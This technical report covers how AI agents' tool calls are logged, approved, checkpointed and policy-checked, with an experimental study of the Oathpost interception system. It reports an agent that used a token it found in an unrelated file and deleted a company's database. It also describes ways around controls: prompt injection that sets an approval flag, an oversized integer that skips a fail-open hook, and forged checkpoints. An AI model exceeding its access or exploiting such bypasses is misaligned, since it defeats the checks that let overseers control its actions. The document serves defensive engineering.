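Prompts, answers and tool arguments often contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns about this and makes recording the messages optional, so they may be missing from a record. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, also gave the size of the data as a reason to let operators turn recording off.

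According to Greptime, the conventions offer three ways to handle content. By default, the software does not record it. The software can instead put the content directly on the span, where anyone with access to the traces can read it, or store it elsewhere, with its own access and retention rules, and put only a reference on the span. Greptime reports that the specification recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or a large volume of telemetry.

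With the default setting, the trace would show that the agent called `issue_refund` but not the amount or the order. Storing the content separately and referencing it in the trace solves that problem only until the content is deleted. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days and keeps traces for a year, someone investigating a dispute in the third month will find only a reference to deleted content. The shop could copy the few arguments that matter, such as the order number and amount, into a decision record that it keeps longer than the conversation.

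Traces normally go into an ordinary database, where an administrator or an agent that finds the right credentials can change or delete them. Storing the records under a separate account that can add entries but not change them makes this harder. Another method, tested later in the Oathpost experiment, makes alterations detectable by linking each decision record to the one before it with a hash, a short value computed from the record's contents.

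Such protections preserve what the runtime wrote, but they don't prove that the record is correct or complete. A faulty runtime could record a refund that never happened or omit one that did. The span from the payment server gives stronger evidence if another organisation keeps its own copy. Even when the trace breaks between the two systems, the shop can check the payment provider's list of refunds for any that have no matching decision in its own records. Whether the law requires such records depends on the system and its use, as a later section explains.

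### Detecting and reconstructing mistakes

Telemetry is most useful against mistakes that repeat or develop slowly. Counting tool spans per conversation could have caught the 43 duplicate support tickets, and token counts can show when an agent is stuck in an expensive loop. But TinyFish notes that the format has nothing that sets a budget or proves that the runtime enforced one.

Investigators can often learn things about an event from the sequence of spans that they could not learn from a model's later explanation. For the refund, the trace shows that the agent looked up the order before requesting the money. If the shop recorded the results, the trace also shows what the lookup returned. Wang cautions that spans for planning and agent steps do not expose a model's private reasoning. Investigators should therefore rely mainly on recorded actions and inputs.

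### Measuring a gate's errors

A company can also use decision records to estimate how often its gate is wrong, if it records the calls the gate allowed as well as those it blocked. Suppose a gate blocks 200 calls and allows 20,000 in one month. Reviewers check all the blocked calls and find that 120 were dangerous and 80 were harmless. They also check a random sample of 500 allowed calls and find two that the gate should have blocked.

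Two in 500 is 0.4 per cent, which suggests about 80 dangerous calls among the 20,000. The gate would then have missed 80 of 200 dangerous calls, a miss rate of 40 per cent. It would have blocked 80 of 20,000 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. If the company had kept only the blocked calls, it would have known about the 80 false alarms but not the misses.

The estimate of misses is very uncertain because it rests on two cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of dangerous calls among those allowed runs from about 10 to 290, which puts the miss rate between 8 and 71 per cent. Reviewing more calls would narrow this range, as would reviewing a larger share of the risky ones, such as refunds just under the limit, and then weighting the results to reflect how common such calls are. Reviewers need to see the arguments and the user's request to judge each call,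 so a gate's error rate is hard to measure if content recording is off.

### When the record arrives

Monitoring software usually receives a span only after the operation has ended. The span for a refund therefore normally arrives after the payment service has accepted the request. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even an immediate alert would have left almost no time for someone to respond.

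An alert can still limit the damage. If a faulty agent issues a $150 refund every 20 seconds and someone stops it after five minutes, the shop loses $2,250 instead of losing money until morning. The shop could shorten the delay by having the alert automatically revoke the agent's permission to issue refunds. The gate would then refuse later calls, but the shop would still have to recover the refunds already paid.

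## Pausing, saving and resuming in Microsoft Agent Framework

In the shop's trace, the shop paid a 150-dollar refund three hours after the model requested it, because a manager had to approve it first. Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source library for building agents in .NET and Python, handles such a wait by ending the run and starting another when the answer arrives. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 on 3 April, with checkpointing, human approval, and pausing and resuming among its stable features. These features can hold a call for days if the application stores the run's state in the right place, but they do not guarantee that the shop pays an approved refund only once.

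### How a tool call waits for approval

The developer marks a tool as needing approval where the code defines it. In Python this takes one setting:

```
@tool(approval_mode="always_require")
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: int) -> str:
    ...
```

In .NET, the developer wraps the function in an object called `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`. A refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes the refund.
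2. The framework does not call the function. It ends the run without a final answer and returns an approval request that contains the proposed call.
3. The application shows the request to a manager.
4. The application sends the decision, true or false, back to the agent in a new run.
5. If the decision is true, the framework calls the function and gives the model the result. If it is false, the function does not run.

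Microsoft's tutorial makes the application responsible for steps 3 and 4. The framework supplies no screen for the manager and sends no notification.

The setting applies to every call to the tool, whatever the amount, so a 20-dollar refund would also wait for a manager. The shop could write two tools, one that requires approval and one that doesn't but whose code rejects refunds above 100 dollars. It could also have the application approve small refunds automatically, but that code would then be part of the gate and need the same testing.

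### A suspended run and a flag

Companies use the phrase "requires human approval" for different designs. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes one that posts a card in Microsoft Teams with no workflow waiting for the answer, and another that accepts a true-or-false field filled in by the calling service. Bertram counts a design as a gate only if the run stops before the tool call and continues after an identified person has decided.

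If the shop's refund service accepted any request containing `"approved": true`, any program that can send requests could set that field, including the agent. Text planted in a customer's message might cause the model to set it. With a suspended run, the model has no such field to fill in, and a decision must match a call that is already waiting.

Bertram slightly overstates the contrast, because Agent Framework also receives the decision as a true-or-false value from the application. The value doesn't show whether a manager clicked a button or code wrote `true`. Suspending the run therefore protects against the model, but protection against other software depends on who can send the decision.

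Bertram sets three tests for a gate:

- The run stopped before the tool executed and stayed stopped when its container restarted.
- A named person, not a shared key, gave the answer.
- A record shows what that person saw.

Foundry, Microsoft's hosting service for agents, provides the first. It has no approver role or built-in approval record, so the shop has to write the code for the other two.

### Who may answer

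Foundry accepts shared keys as well as logins through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. A key gives full access regardless of the roles a company has assigned, so anyone who found one could approve a refund, much as PocketOS's agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. Bertram advises turning keys off before building anything else. The change can take minutes, and sometimes hours, to reach the gateway that checks logins, so he also recommends sending a request with the old key to confirm that Foundry rejects it.

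Roles don't fully determine who may approve either. An approver needs at least the Foundry User role, but the project's managed identity (the account its own software runs under) needs that role too. A check for this role alone would accept an approval from the software. The shop needs its own list of managers, and it should take the approver's name from the login token, not from the text of the reply.

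A developer could easily leave out the approver's identity. In Microsoft's sample workflow for expense claims, the reply that resumes the run has a field for the decision and one for an optional comment, but none that identifies the manager.

### Supersteps and checkpoints

The steps above concern a single agent. Developers can also write a workflow, a graph of agents and ordinary functions, called executors, that pass messages to one another. The framework runs the graph in rounds called supersteps. In each superstep, it runs every executor with a message waiting, lets them all finish, and then delivers their messages. *Visualizing and checkpointing workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework* points out that this structure gives the framework clean places to pause.

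The refund might take four supersteps:

| Superstep | What runs | What the checkpoint adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order lookup | the price and delivery date |
| 2 | preparation of the approval request | the pending request, with order and amount |
| 3, after the manager's answer | refund | the payment service's confirmation |
| 4 | email to the customer and entry in the accounts, in parallel | both results |

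According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework saves a checkpoint at the end of each superstep if the developer has turned checkpointing on. The checkpoint contains the executors' state, the messages for the next superstep, pending requests and responses, and any state the executors share. *Still Not Durable*, an article by Diagrid, which has a competing product, also lists a link to the previous checkpoint and a hash of the graph's structure. The hash can show that a developer has added or removed a step since the checkpoint, but not that the shop lowered its refund limit inside a step while a request was waiting.

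A checkpoint includes an executor's own variables only if the developer writes a method to save them. For example, the refund step might enforce a 500-dollar daily limit by keeping a running total in a variable. Without a method to save it, the total returns to zero whenever the workflow restarts from a checkpoint, and the agent can refund another 500 dollars.

Since the checkpoint comes after the whole superstep, a crash before one parallel step finishes also means that all of them run again on restart. If the process crashes after the refund is entered in the accounts but before the email is sent, the latest checkpoint is from the end of superstep 3. The restart repeats both steps, and the accounts may show the refund twice.

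### Answers that arrive days later

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that diagnoses a production fault at 2 a.m. and proposes a repair. The engineer on call gets a notification on their phone but wants to review the proposal at a desk in the morning. By then, the hosting service may have shut down the idle process or replaced its container.

Whether the request survives depends on where the application stored it. The Python version of the framework comes with three kinds of checkpoint storage:

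| Storage | Same machine after a restart | Another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | lost | lost |
| Local disk | kept | normally unavailable |
| Azure Cosmos DB, a hosted database | kept | available |

The application can load a checkpoint into the existing workflow or into a new copy of it. For an approval that may take days, the only dependable option is to keep the checkpoint in shared storage and load it into a new copy. Microsoft's introductory .NET example keeps its checkpoints in memory, so a developer who copies it will lose any paused workflows at the next deployment, even if pausing worked in a demonstration.

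A stored checkpoint also doesn't restart anything by itself. Some program has to detect the crash, find the latest checkpoint and load it. Microsoft's Durable Task extension, which reached general availability on 9 November 2026, does much of this work. It keeps state outside the worker, the process that runs the agent, so that another worker can continue (Microsoft, 2026). No worker has to keep running during an approval. The application must still save its reference to the session. According to a warning in the announcement's sample code, converting the reference to text does not store it.

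The same problem arises when a tool on an MCP server has to ask for approval partway through a call. Until recently, this could mean holding a connection open while somebody decided. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes how the protocol's 28 July 2026 version lets the agent pause without an open connection.

### When nobody answers

Bertram notes that the platform leaves the timeout to the application. For example, the sample program in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) waits five seconds for an answer and asks up to five times before denying the call. It also denies the call if the user cancels or the input fails. After one denial, further requests fail for the rest of that prompt, so repeated requests cannot pressure the user into approving.

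A 25-second deadline suits a live demonstration, but a manager might need two days. The system can still treat silence as refusal, but the longer deadline must fall within the period for which it keeps the session. According to Microsoft's documentation in June 2026, the Durable Task extension deletes an agent session's history and state after 14 idle days by default. A message that arrives later starts a new session with an empty history.

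A manager who approved the coffee grinder's refund on day 15 would therefore be answering a request that no longer existed. The shop should set an approval deadline shorter than the retention period, so that the customer receives a refusal and can complain about it. Bertram quotes Microsoft's statement that a hosted agent can pause "indefinitely", which is true only within such limits. Part of his guide covers the limits that end the wait.

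### A refund paid twice

Even if the manager approves in time and the shop's checkpoints are in shared storage, the customer can still be refunded twice. If the process crashes after the payment but before the next checkpoint, the restarted run resumes from a checkpoint where the refund is still pending and sends it again.

Saving earlier would not solve this. If the runtime recorded the refund as done before sending the request, a crash between the two would leave the customer unpaid but the refund marked as done. The payment and the checkpoint are in different systems, so the runtime cannot update both in one indivisible step.

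*Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) describes how the Durable Task extension narrows the gap. Its example is a support agent that opens a ticket just before the application times out. The conversation records what the user asked for but not whether the work finished, so the extension stores proof of completion separately from the messages. It can then recognise a repeated request for a finished turn even after it has deleted the older messages. Dresher notes that the tool still needs its own check against duplicates in case a crash comes after the tool has acted but before the extension has saved the turn.

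How often this happens depends on the time between payment and checkpoint. Say the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day, evenly spread, and its process crashes without warning once a day. If the checkpoint comes half a second after the payment, each crash interrupts 1,000 × 0.5 / 86,400 refunds on average, or about 0.006, which adds up to roughly two duplicates a year. But an agent's turn often continues after the tool call, because the model still has to write to the customer. If the runtime saves only at the end of the turn, 20 seconds after the payment, each crash interrupts an average of 0.23 refunds, and the shop pays about 85 customers twice in a year.

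These figures are illustrative, and measurements of recovery are scarce. Khan's tests, probably the closest from 2026, show whether a resumed run repeats an action but not how often crashes cause duplicate actions in live services.

### Choosing the idempotency key

The idempotency key saved with the pending call closes the gap from the payment service's side, because the runtime sends it with every attempt:

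| Attempt | Key sent | What the payment service does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | `run-5512/call_07` | finds no earlier use, pays 150 dollars, stores the key and the result |
| After the restart | `run-5512/call_07` | finds the key and returns the stored result without paying |

This works only if both attempts carry the same key, which is harder to arrange for an agent than for an ordinary program. If the runtime has not saved the model's response, it calls the model again after a restart. The new response may contain a different call identifier, or a refund amount of 149.99 dollars instead of 150. A key built from the call's identifier or its arguments would then change, and the service would pay twice. Building the key from the order number alone would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate refund for a second item in that order.

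The approval request is a better basis. The runtime saves it before the pause, the manager approves it once, and the runtime finds the same request after a restart. Small refunds need no approval, so there is no pause at which the runtime would naturally save anything. For those, it should save the model's proposed call before executing it.

Microsoft's integration for Pydantic AI, another agent framework, records each model response and each tool result as a separate step, according to Dresher's *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* (2026). Recovery reuses the recorded response, so the model can't propose something different. Dresher's companion article, *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents* (2026), warns that steps run "at least once, not exactly once". The LangGraph integration gives each call a lasting identifier, `durable_call_id`, to use as the key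 for detecting duplicates, but leaves it to the developer to reject them where the outside change takes place.

The payment service must check the key and reserve it in one operation, or two simultaneous attempts could both find the key unused. Services also discard old keys, and the payment company Stripe may do so after as little as 24 hours. If an outage lasts three days after the refund is sent, the service may no longer recognize the key on a retry and could issue a second refund. A three-day wait for a manager's approval doesn't create this risk, because the service first receives the key when the refund is sent.

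Some services don't accept a key. The shop's runtime could then search the service's list of recent refunds before trying again. Or it could record that an attempt has started and, if it finds that record without a result after a crash, hand the case to a person. With the second method, the runtime never automatically pays a refund twice, but a customer whose refund failed has to wait until someone reviews the case.

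### A test that counts refunds

The shop can test all of this with a fake payment service that counts the refunds it accepts. The count is more reliable than the agent's messages, because a model that receives one confirmation will report one refund even if the service accepted two.

| What the tester does | Refunds expected |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | 1 |
| Rejects the request, then sends three more messages | 0 |
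| Approves the request, then sends three more messages | 1 |
| Sends the same approval twice | 1 |
| Lets the deadline pass, then approves | 0 |
| Stops the process during the wait, resumes on another machine, then approves | 1 |
| Stops the process after the payment but before the checkpoint, then resumes | 1 |

The extra messages matter because the old call and its approval may remain in the conversation that the runtime loads for each later turn. A faulty runtime could treat that approval as new and pay the refund again when the customer writes "thank you". For the last row, the fake service should accept the refund and then stop the runtime before replying, because stopping it at random times would rarely hit the half-second between acceptance and reply.

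A tester should also leave two refunds pending, approve one and check that the service paid the approved one. A manager may still approve a request without reading it, which is a separate weakness of human approval that these tests can't detect.

### What LangGraph and Temporal run again

Frameworks differ in how much work they repeat after a pause. In LangGraph, a node can ask for approval by calling a function named `interrupt()`. When the answer arrives, the node starts again from its first line:

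```
def refund_node(state):
    send_email("We have received your refund request.")
    decision = interrupt("Refund 150 dollars?")
    if decision == "approve":
        issue_refund(state["order_id"], 150)
```

On the second pass, `interrupt()` returns the manager's answer instead of pausing, so the refund happens once, but the customer receives the email twice, the behaviour Khan confirmed. Developers can avoid this by moving the email after the pause or into its own node. A node with several pauses needs more care because LangGraph matches saved answers to pauses by order. If the code takes a different path on the second pass, an approval for one action could count for another.

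Agent Framework's workflows avoid this problem in .NET by making the pause a separate node. The step that prepared the request finishes before the wait begins, and the answer goes to the step after the pause.

Temporal, an open-source system for long-running programs, keeps a history of events. Developers put code that interacts with external systems into functions called activities, and Temporal records each activity's result in the history. After a crash, a worker reruns the workflow's code from the beginning, but completed activities return their recorded results instead of running again. The email in the example would go out only once if Temporal had recorded its completion. By default, an activity with no recorded result runs again, so the refund needs a key here too.

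| System | What it saves | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework workflows | a snapshot after each superstep | after a crash, every executor in the interrupted superstep |
| LangGraph | a snapshot after each superstep | after a pause, the paused node from its first line |
| Temporal | a record of each completed activity | the workflow's code, and any activity without a recorded result |

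Replay repeats the least outside work, but it requires the code to take the same path every time. A workflow that reads the clock or calls a model directly, outside an activity, may take a different branch during replay and no longer match its history. Changing the code while a request is pending can cause the same mismatch. The Durable Task extension also recovers by replay, and the package page for *agent-framework-durabletask 1.0.0* warns that after one upgrade of the underlying library, some older histories can follow a different branch and fail. The longer an approval takes, the more likely an upgrade is to happen while the run is pending, so a buyer should ask to see an upgrade performed while a run is waiting for approval.

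### Resuming and undoing

Claude Code's file rewind, which Anthropic introduced in September 2025, does slightly more than a checkpoint because it also restores files. Claude Code saves the state of files before Claude edits them, and a user can type `/rewind` to return to an earlier prompt and restore the conversation, the files or both.

Rewinding undoes only the changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It does not restore a file that Claude deletes by running `rm` in the shell, and it cannot reverse a request to an outside service, such as the `volumeDelete` call at PocketOS.

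Restoring a checkpoint that no longer matches the outside world is especially dangerous when the agent moves money. Agent Framework lets a program restore any saved checkpoint, including one from before the refund. If an engineer restores the checkpoint from the end of superstep 2 to correct a mistake in the email, the workflow will ask the manager to approve a refund that the customer has already received. A second approval does no harm, because that checkpoint contains the original key. But if the engineer goes back to superstep 1, the workflow creates a new approval request with a new key, so the payment service can't detect the duplicate by its key and may issue the refund again.

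Reversing a refund takes a new action, such as charging the customer again, and that may require her consent. The shop would have to provide a tool for this action, with its own approval rule and idempotency key.

### Altered checkpoints

An attacker could also tamper with saved state. Microsoft's file and Cosmos DB storage for Python use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, to store values that don't fit into plain JSON. Loading a pickle can call functions named in the saved data, so a forged checkpoint could run an attacker's code on the machine that resumes the workflow.

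By default, Microsoft's storage loads only the framework's own types and basic types such as numbers, dates and common collections. Developers can also allow types from their application. If they forget one, the workflow fails when it loads the checkpoint, which may be days after saving it and just when a manager has answered. Even with this restriction, Microsoft tells developers to treat the storage as trusted, private infrastructure and never to load a checkpoint that somebody may have altered. Developers who cannot accept pickle at all have to keep checkpoints in memory or write their own storage.

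LangGraph had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-64439. In versions of its checkpoint package before 3.0, a crafted checkpoint in one saved-state format could specify a function that ran when LangGraph loaded the checkpoint.

A list of safe types does not catch a false value of a permitted type. Someone with write access to the storage could change the pending refund from 150 dollars to 1,500 after the manager has approved it, and the checkpoint would load normally. An agent with a shell could make the same change if its checkpoints were files on the same disk. The shop can protect against this by keeping a hash of the approved arguments in the decision record, under an account the agent cannot use, and checking the call against it just before issuing the refund.

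Checkpoints also hold conversations and customer details, and copies may exist elsewhere. Dresher warns that storing LangGraph's checkpoints in a company's own database does not keep the data out of Microsoft's scheduler, because the inputs and outputs of each durable step still pass through the scheduler's history. A company that deletes a customer's data on request therefore has to clear it from both the database and that history.

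## One policy tested at four interception points in Oathpost

Claude Code checks tool calls inside a coding agent, and AgentCore checks them at a gateway. A company with several kinds of agent may need both, and it will expect one policy to produce the same decision at each. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested whether this holds in Oathpost, a system he built to check and record agents' tool calls. In 1,865 comparisons, the decisions never differed between interception points. At one of them, however, a very large number in a tool call kept the call from reaching the policy, and under the default settings Oathpost did not block it.

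### Four routes to one decision point

Oathpost can intercept a call in four places. All four query the same policy decision point, but the four places receive different information about the call.

| Interception point | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | every argument and the tool's definition | the network destination |
| MCP gateway | the tool's name and arguments | calls that don't use MCP |
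| Network proxy | the destination and the top-level fields of the request | the tool's definition |
| Coding agent's hook, a program that runs before each tool call | the tool's name and input, as the coding agent reports them | what a shell command does after it starts |

The decision point evaluates every request twice, once with a Python program and once with Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. If the two results differ on which rules the call breaks, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision. Otherwise, it saves a record of the decision and then returns the decision.

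Each agent role has two settings that are easy to confuse. The mode determines whether the policy blocks calls ("enforce") or only records what it would have blocked ("observe"). The fail mode determines whether a call proceeds when no decision is available. By default, Oathpost lets the call proceed ("fail-open"), even for roles in enforce mode.

### Sending the same cases through all four

Differential testing gives the same input to programs that should behave alike and compares their outputs. Shaw sent descriptions of tool calls ("cases") through all four interception points and used the wrapper's results as the baseline. Oathpost's test suite supplied 180 usable cases. Shaw generated 1,360 more from kinds of input that programs often interpret differently, such as very large integers, numbers written as text, look-alike letters and unusual spellings of network addresses.

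For each case, the test recorded the request that reached the decision point, the decision point's answer, and whether a dummy tool behind the interception point ran. It compared the decision, the verdict on every rule, and several other fields with the baseline, and checked that the log contained exactly one matching decision record.

The MCP gateway carried 345 cases, the proxy 1,173 and the hook 347, and none of these 1,865 comparisons showed a difference. All four interception points use the same decision point, so the result mainly shows that they describe calls to it accurately. A product with a separate rule engine at each point would have more ways to produce inconsistent decisions.

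Shaw wrote Oathpost, its test suite, the generated cases and the faults he later injected. He ran everything on one laptop against a policy made for the test. He did report a defect in his own product, which counts in the study's favour. However, nobody else can repeat the experiment yet, because he has published the raw data but not Oathpost's source code.

### A number too large for the hook

In one of Shaw's examples, the policy lets a research agent's search tool return at most 100 results, so a call that asks for 10³⁰ should be denied at every interception point. The wrapper, the gateway and the proxy denied it, and each denial left a record. The hook never queried the decision point. This happened in five of the generated cases, all with integers whose absolute value was at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion).

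The cause was the hook's check on the size of a call's input, which runs before the hook requests a decision. The check converts the input to a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data. The conversion library accepts integers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, the range that ordinary floating-point numbers represent exactly. Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, warns that larger integers may not arrive intact and recommends sending them as text. The hook treated the library's error as if the input exceeded four megabytes, on the assumption that the decision point would refuse the input too, but the decision point accepts such integers and decides normally.

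Shaw then ran the hook alone, in enforce mode, with a stand-in decision point that would deny every call:

| Integer in the call | Fail mode | Decision point asked | Result | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ − 1 | closed | yes | denied | decision record |
| 2⁵³ − 1 | open | yes | denied | decision record |
| 2⁵³ | closed | no | refused | no decision record |
| 2⁵³ | open | no | no verdict | one more on a counter of evidence gaps |

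An evidence gap is a call for which no decision record exists. In a fail-closed session, the defect causes a wrong explanation, a missing record and some needless refusals. In a fail-open session, an agent could make any call bypass the policy by adding one large integer to its arguments. An attacker could get the agent to do this by planting instructions in a web page. A bypass could also happen by accident, because some services use 64-bit integers as record IDs, and many of these exceed the limit.

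The default fail mode made this serious, because an administrator who set a role to "enforce" and changed nothing else would have had a fail-open session. The hook would also have shown the user the message "observe mode lets it run", although the role was in enforce mode.

When a hook returns nothing, Claude Code passes the call to its normal permission process, according to Anthropic's hooks documentation, so the user or the auto mode classifier might still stop it. Shaw did not test the hook with a real coding agent, so his result shows that Oathpost's policy no longer determined whether the call ran, but not that a forbidden call actually ran.

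### Hooks that fail open elsewhere

Coding agents' own hook systems have similar defaults. In Claude Code, most actions go ahead if a hook crashes, so a policy hook with a mistyped file path lets everything through. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to "block" to prevent this. Cursor's *Hooks* describes an equivalent setting, `failClosed`, which is off by default.

A user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, shows how easily such a failure can happen. The user's hook was supposed to block `git push` and repeated the blocked command in its JSON reply. When the command contained quotation marks or line breaks, the JSON became invalid and Cursor ran the command. A Cursor employee agreed that failing open is "the wrong default" for hooks meant for security.

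Turning on `failClosed` doesn't cover every failure either. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user had turned it on, but Cursor's agent still read files that the hook was supposed to protect. On Windows, Cursor had put an invisible character at the start of the hook's input. According to a Cursor employee, the user's script couldn't parse the input and its error handling returned "allow", so Cursor received what looked like a valid approval. The script had worked when the user ran it by hand because that input lacked the character. A gate therefore needs to be tested through the agent that will use it.

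### An outage under each fail mode

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), a companion study, measured what the fail mode does when part of Oathpost stops working. In each one-minute run, Shaw made calls through the wrapper and shut down one component for about 20 seconds in the middle. When that component was the database, Oathpost refused 199 of 2,183 calls from a fail-closed role (about 9 per cent), and 62 of 1,888 calls from a fail-open role ran without a decision. No fail-closed call went ahead without a recorded approval in any of the runs.

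The fail-open role was in observe mode, where every call proceeds anyway, so the 62 calls are a count of unchecked calls rather than of forbidden actions that got through. But with the shipped default, a role in enforce mode would also fail open during an outage.

When they fail open, the wrapper leaves better evidence than the hook. The wrapper saves a marker to disk for each unchecked call before the call proceeds. The hook only increments its counter of evidence gaps, which shows how many calls went unchecked but not which ones.

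### Hash-chained records and missing entries

Oathpost links its decision records in a hash chain, computing each record's hash from its own contents and the previous hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes record 40 from "deny" to "allow", its stored hash no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to record 41.

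If the newest records disappear, the chain still passes every check because the remaining records form a shorter chain. Shaw deliberately caused this failure by letting the database confirm records before writing them to disk, then killing it. Over five runs, the chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet all five passed verification. He also ran 70 tests with the normal setting, most of them with one of 13 kinds of failure, and the chain contained all 125,112 decisions that clients received.

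He could detect the seven losses only because the clients had kept their own lists of answers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes this a general requirement. To support a claim that an agent's log is complete, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass, such as a mail gateway's delivery log or the payment provider's list of refunds.

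Someone with full control of the database could also rewrite the whole chain and recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another system for authorising agents' calls, lets operators copy the latest hash to external storage that does not allow changes, so a rewritten chain would no longer match the copy. Its hashes cover a digest of each call's contents instead of the contents, so a company can delete customers' data after 30 days and still verify the chain.

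An "allow" in the chain does not prove that the action took place. In Shaw's tests, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the wrapper's two-second timeout, when it would already have applied the fail mode. Under fail-closed, the chain would then list an approved refund that the agent never issued.

A log can also lose records when several agents write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured silent losses of 9.66 per cent with two simultaneous writers and 31.32 per cent with eight. Oathpost avoids this by adding each customer's records one at a time, which limits its speed. On Shaw's laptop, it could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while returning 99 per cent of answers within half a second. That is probably enough for a support team's agents, but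 a company with thousands of busy agents would need to test it.

### What the interception points could not carry

The 1,865 comparisons include only cases that an interception point could carry in full. Some cases contain details that an interception point cannot pass on. An ordinary web request, for example, has no field for who delegated a task to the agent. The hook could not carry 1,188 (77 per cent) of the 1,540 cases that the decision point can evaluate.

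| | MCP gateway | Network proxy | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |
| Not carried because of test configuration | 878 | 0 | 857 |
| Not carried because of the product's limits | 317 | 367 | 331 |
| No decision, because of the integer defect | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Much of the gap comes from how Shaw set up the tests. At the hook, the tests presented every tool as an MCP tool. If they had presented some as the coding agent's own file or web tools, the hook would have passed on a path or an address for those. The tests also ran the MCP gateway without the settings that attach a destination to a tool. Shaw worked out how much of the gap comes from the tests and how much from the products by reading the code, not by running further tests. If he is right, each of the three interception points would be unable to carry between a fifth and a quarter of the cases however the tests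 were set up.

The 77 per cent figure also depends on the mix of cases. More than half of the generated cases vary a network address or a path, the kind of detail missing from the hook tests. The hook could not carry 92 of Oathpost's original 180 cases, about half. The gateway and the proxy carried all 266 cases involving rules about arguments, and the hook carried all but the five with oversized integers.

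When a call lacks a detail that a rule checks, Oathpost skips the rule instead of refusing the call. Suppose a rule lets the shop's agent send requests only to the payment provider. If the MCP gateway supplies no destination, the decision point marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. Someone has to read the decision record to find out that the rule did not apply.

These figures also leave out calls that bypass every interception point. *guardscope* (2026) measures those by comparing a control's decision records with the operating system kernel's record of what the agent did.

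### Faults that left the answer unchanged

To check that the tests could detect differences if there were any, Shaw injected ten kinds of fault into the gateway, the proxy and the hook, such as forwarding a call that the decision point had denied. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could have had an effect. This was expected because the faults came from the test suite's own catalogue.

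In 217 cases, Shaw made an interception point drop the call's arguments before requesting a decision. Comparing the decisions exposed the fault in 120 cases. In the other 97, the decision was the same as before, and only the recorded request showed that the arguments were missing.

The shop could have this problem with its rule against refunds to account C-4471. If a faulty gateway dropped the account number from every request, refunds to other accounts would still get the right answer. The shop might learn of the fault only when the suspected fraudster requested a refund. Comparing the recorded request with the original call would reveal the fault on the first refund.

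Shaw also used mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program's code, one at a time, and counts how many the tests detect. The tests missed 73 of 149 changes to the interception points' code and 86 of the 343 usable changes to the policy engines and the code they share. Some of the missed changes had no effect on behaviour, so no test could have caught them. Others exposed gaps in the tests. For instance, the original test cases would not reveal that the gateway or the proxy had stopped reporting whose authority an agent was acting under.

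The two policy engines were a useful but incomplete check on each other. For 228 of the 343 changes, they disagreed on at least one case, so Oathpost would have refused to decide on such requests. However, the engines share some code, such as the code that reads network addresses, and a mistake there can cause the same error in both. Five changes did this, and the tests caught them only because a person had written the correct answers in advance.

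### Time per decision

| Interception point | Median, milliseconds | 99th percentile, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | 39.5 | 68.1 |
| Coding agent's hook | 43.9 | 72.5 |
| Network proxy | 54.7 | 90.8 |
| MCP gateway | 91.8 | 139.9 |

These times include running both policy engines and saving the decision record. In the companion study, saving the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision when few requests were arriving. Over a run of 200 tool calls, the median times add up to about 8 seconds at the wrapper and 18 seconds at the MCP gateway, usually a small fraction of the time the model takes.

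The timings are more reliable for ranking the four interception points than for predicting what a company would measure. Shaw ran the interception points in the same process as the timer, which probably slowed them down, and all communication stayed on one laptop. The hook's timing also excludes the time a coding agent takes to start it.

### What a buyer needs to ask

Two companies could load the same policy into Oathpost and both truthfully say that the product supports policy enforcement. Suppose one uses the wrapper with the fail mode set to closed, and the other uses the hook in enforce mode with the default fail mode. A forbidden call containing an oversized integer would produce a denial and a decision record at the first company, but no verdict and one more evidence gap at the second. But the first company's wrapper receives no network destination, so it cannot enforce a rule about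 where data may go.

A buyer therefore needs to know where a product intercepts calls, what happens when it gets no decision, and what record that leaves. Shaw advises operators to set every enforcing role to fail closed and to check that the rules they rely on at each interception point can take effect there. A vendor can demonstrate much of this in a few minutes by sending a forbidden call through the buyer's agent, then stopping the decision point and sending the call again.

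## What the EU AI Act and US guidance require

The EU AI Act will require automatic logs and effective human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. It does not specify which tool calls need approval, what a decision record must contain, or whether a company must be able to recover an interrupted run. US agencies' guidance on agents is so far either voluntary or unfinished.

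### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act has no category for agents. It defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that issues refunds fits that definition, but the duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended purpose.

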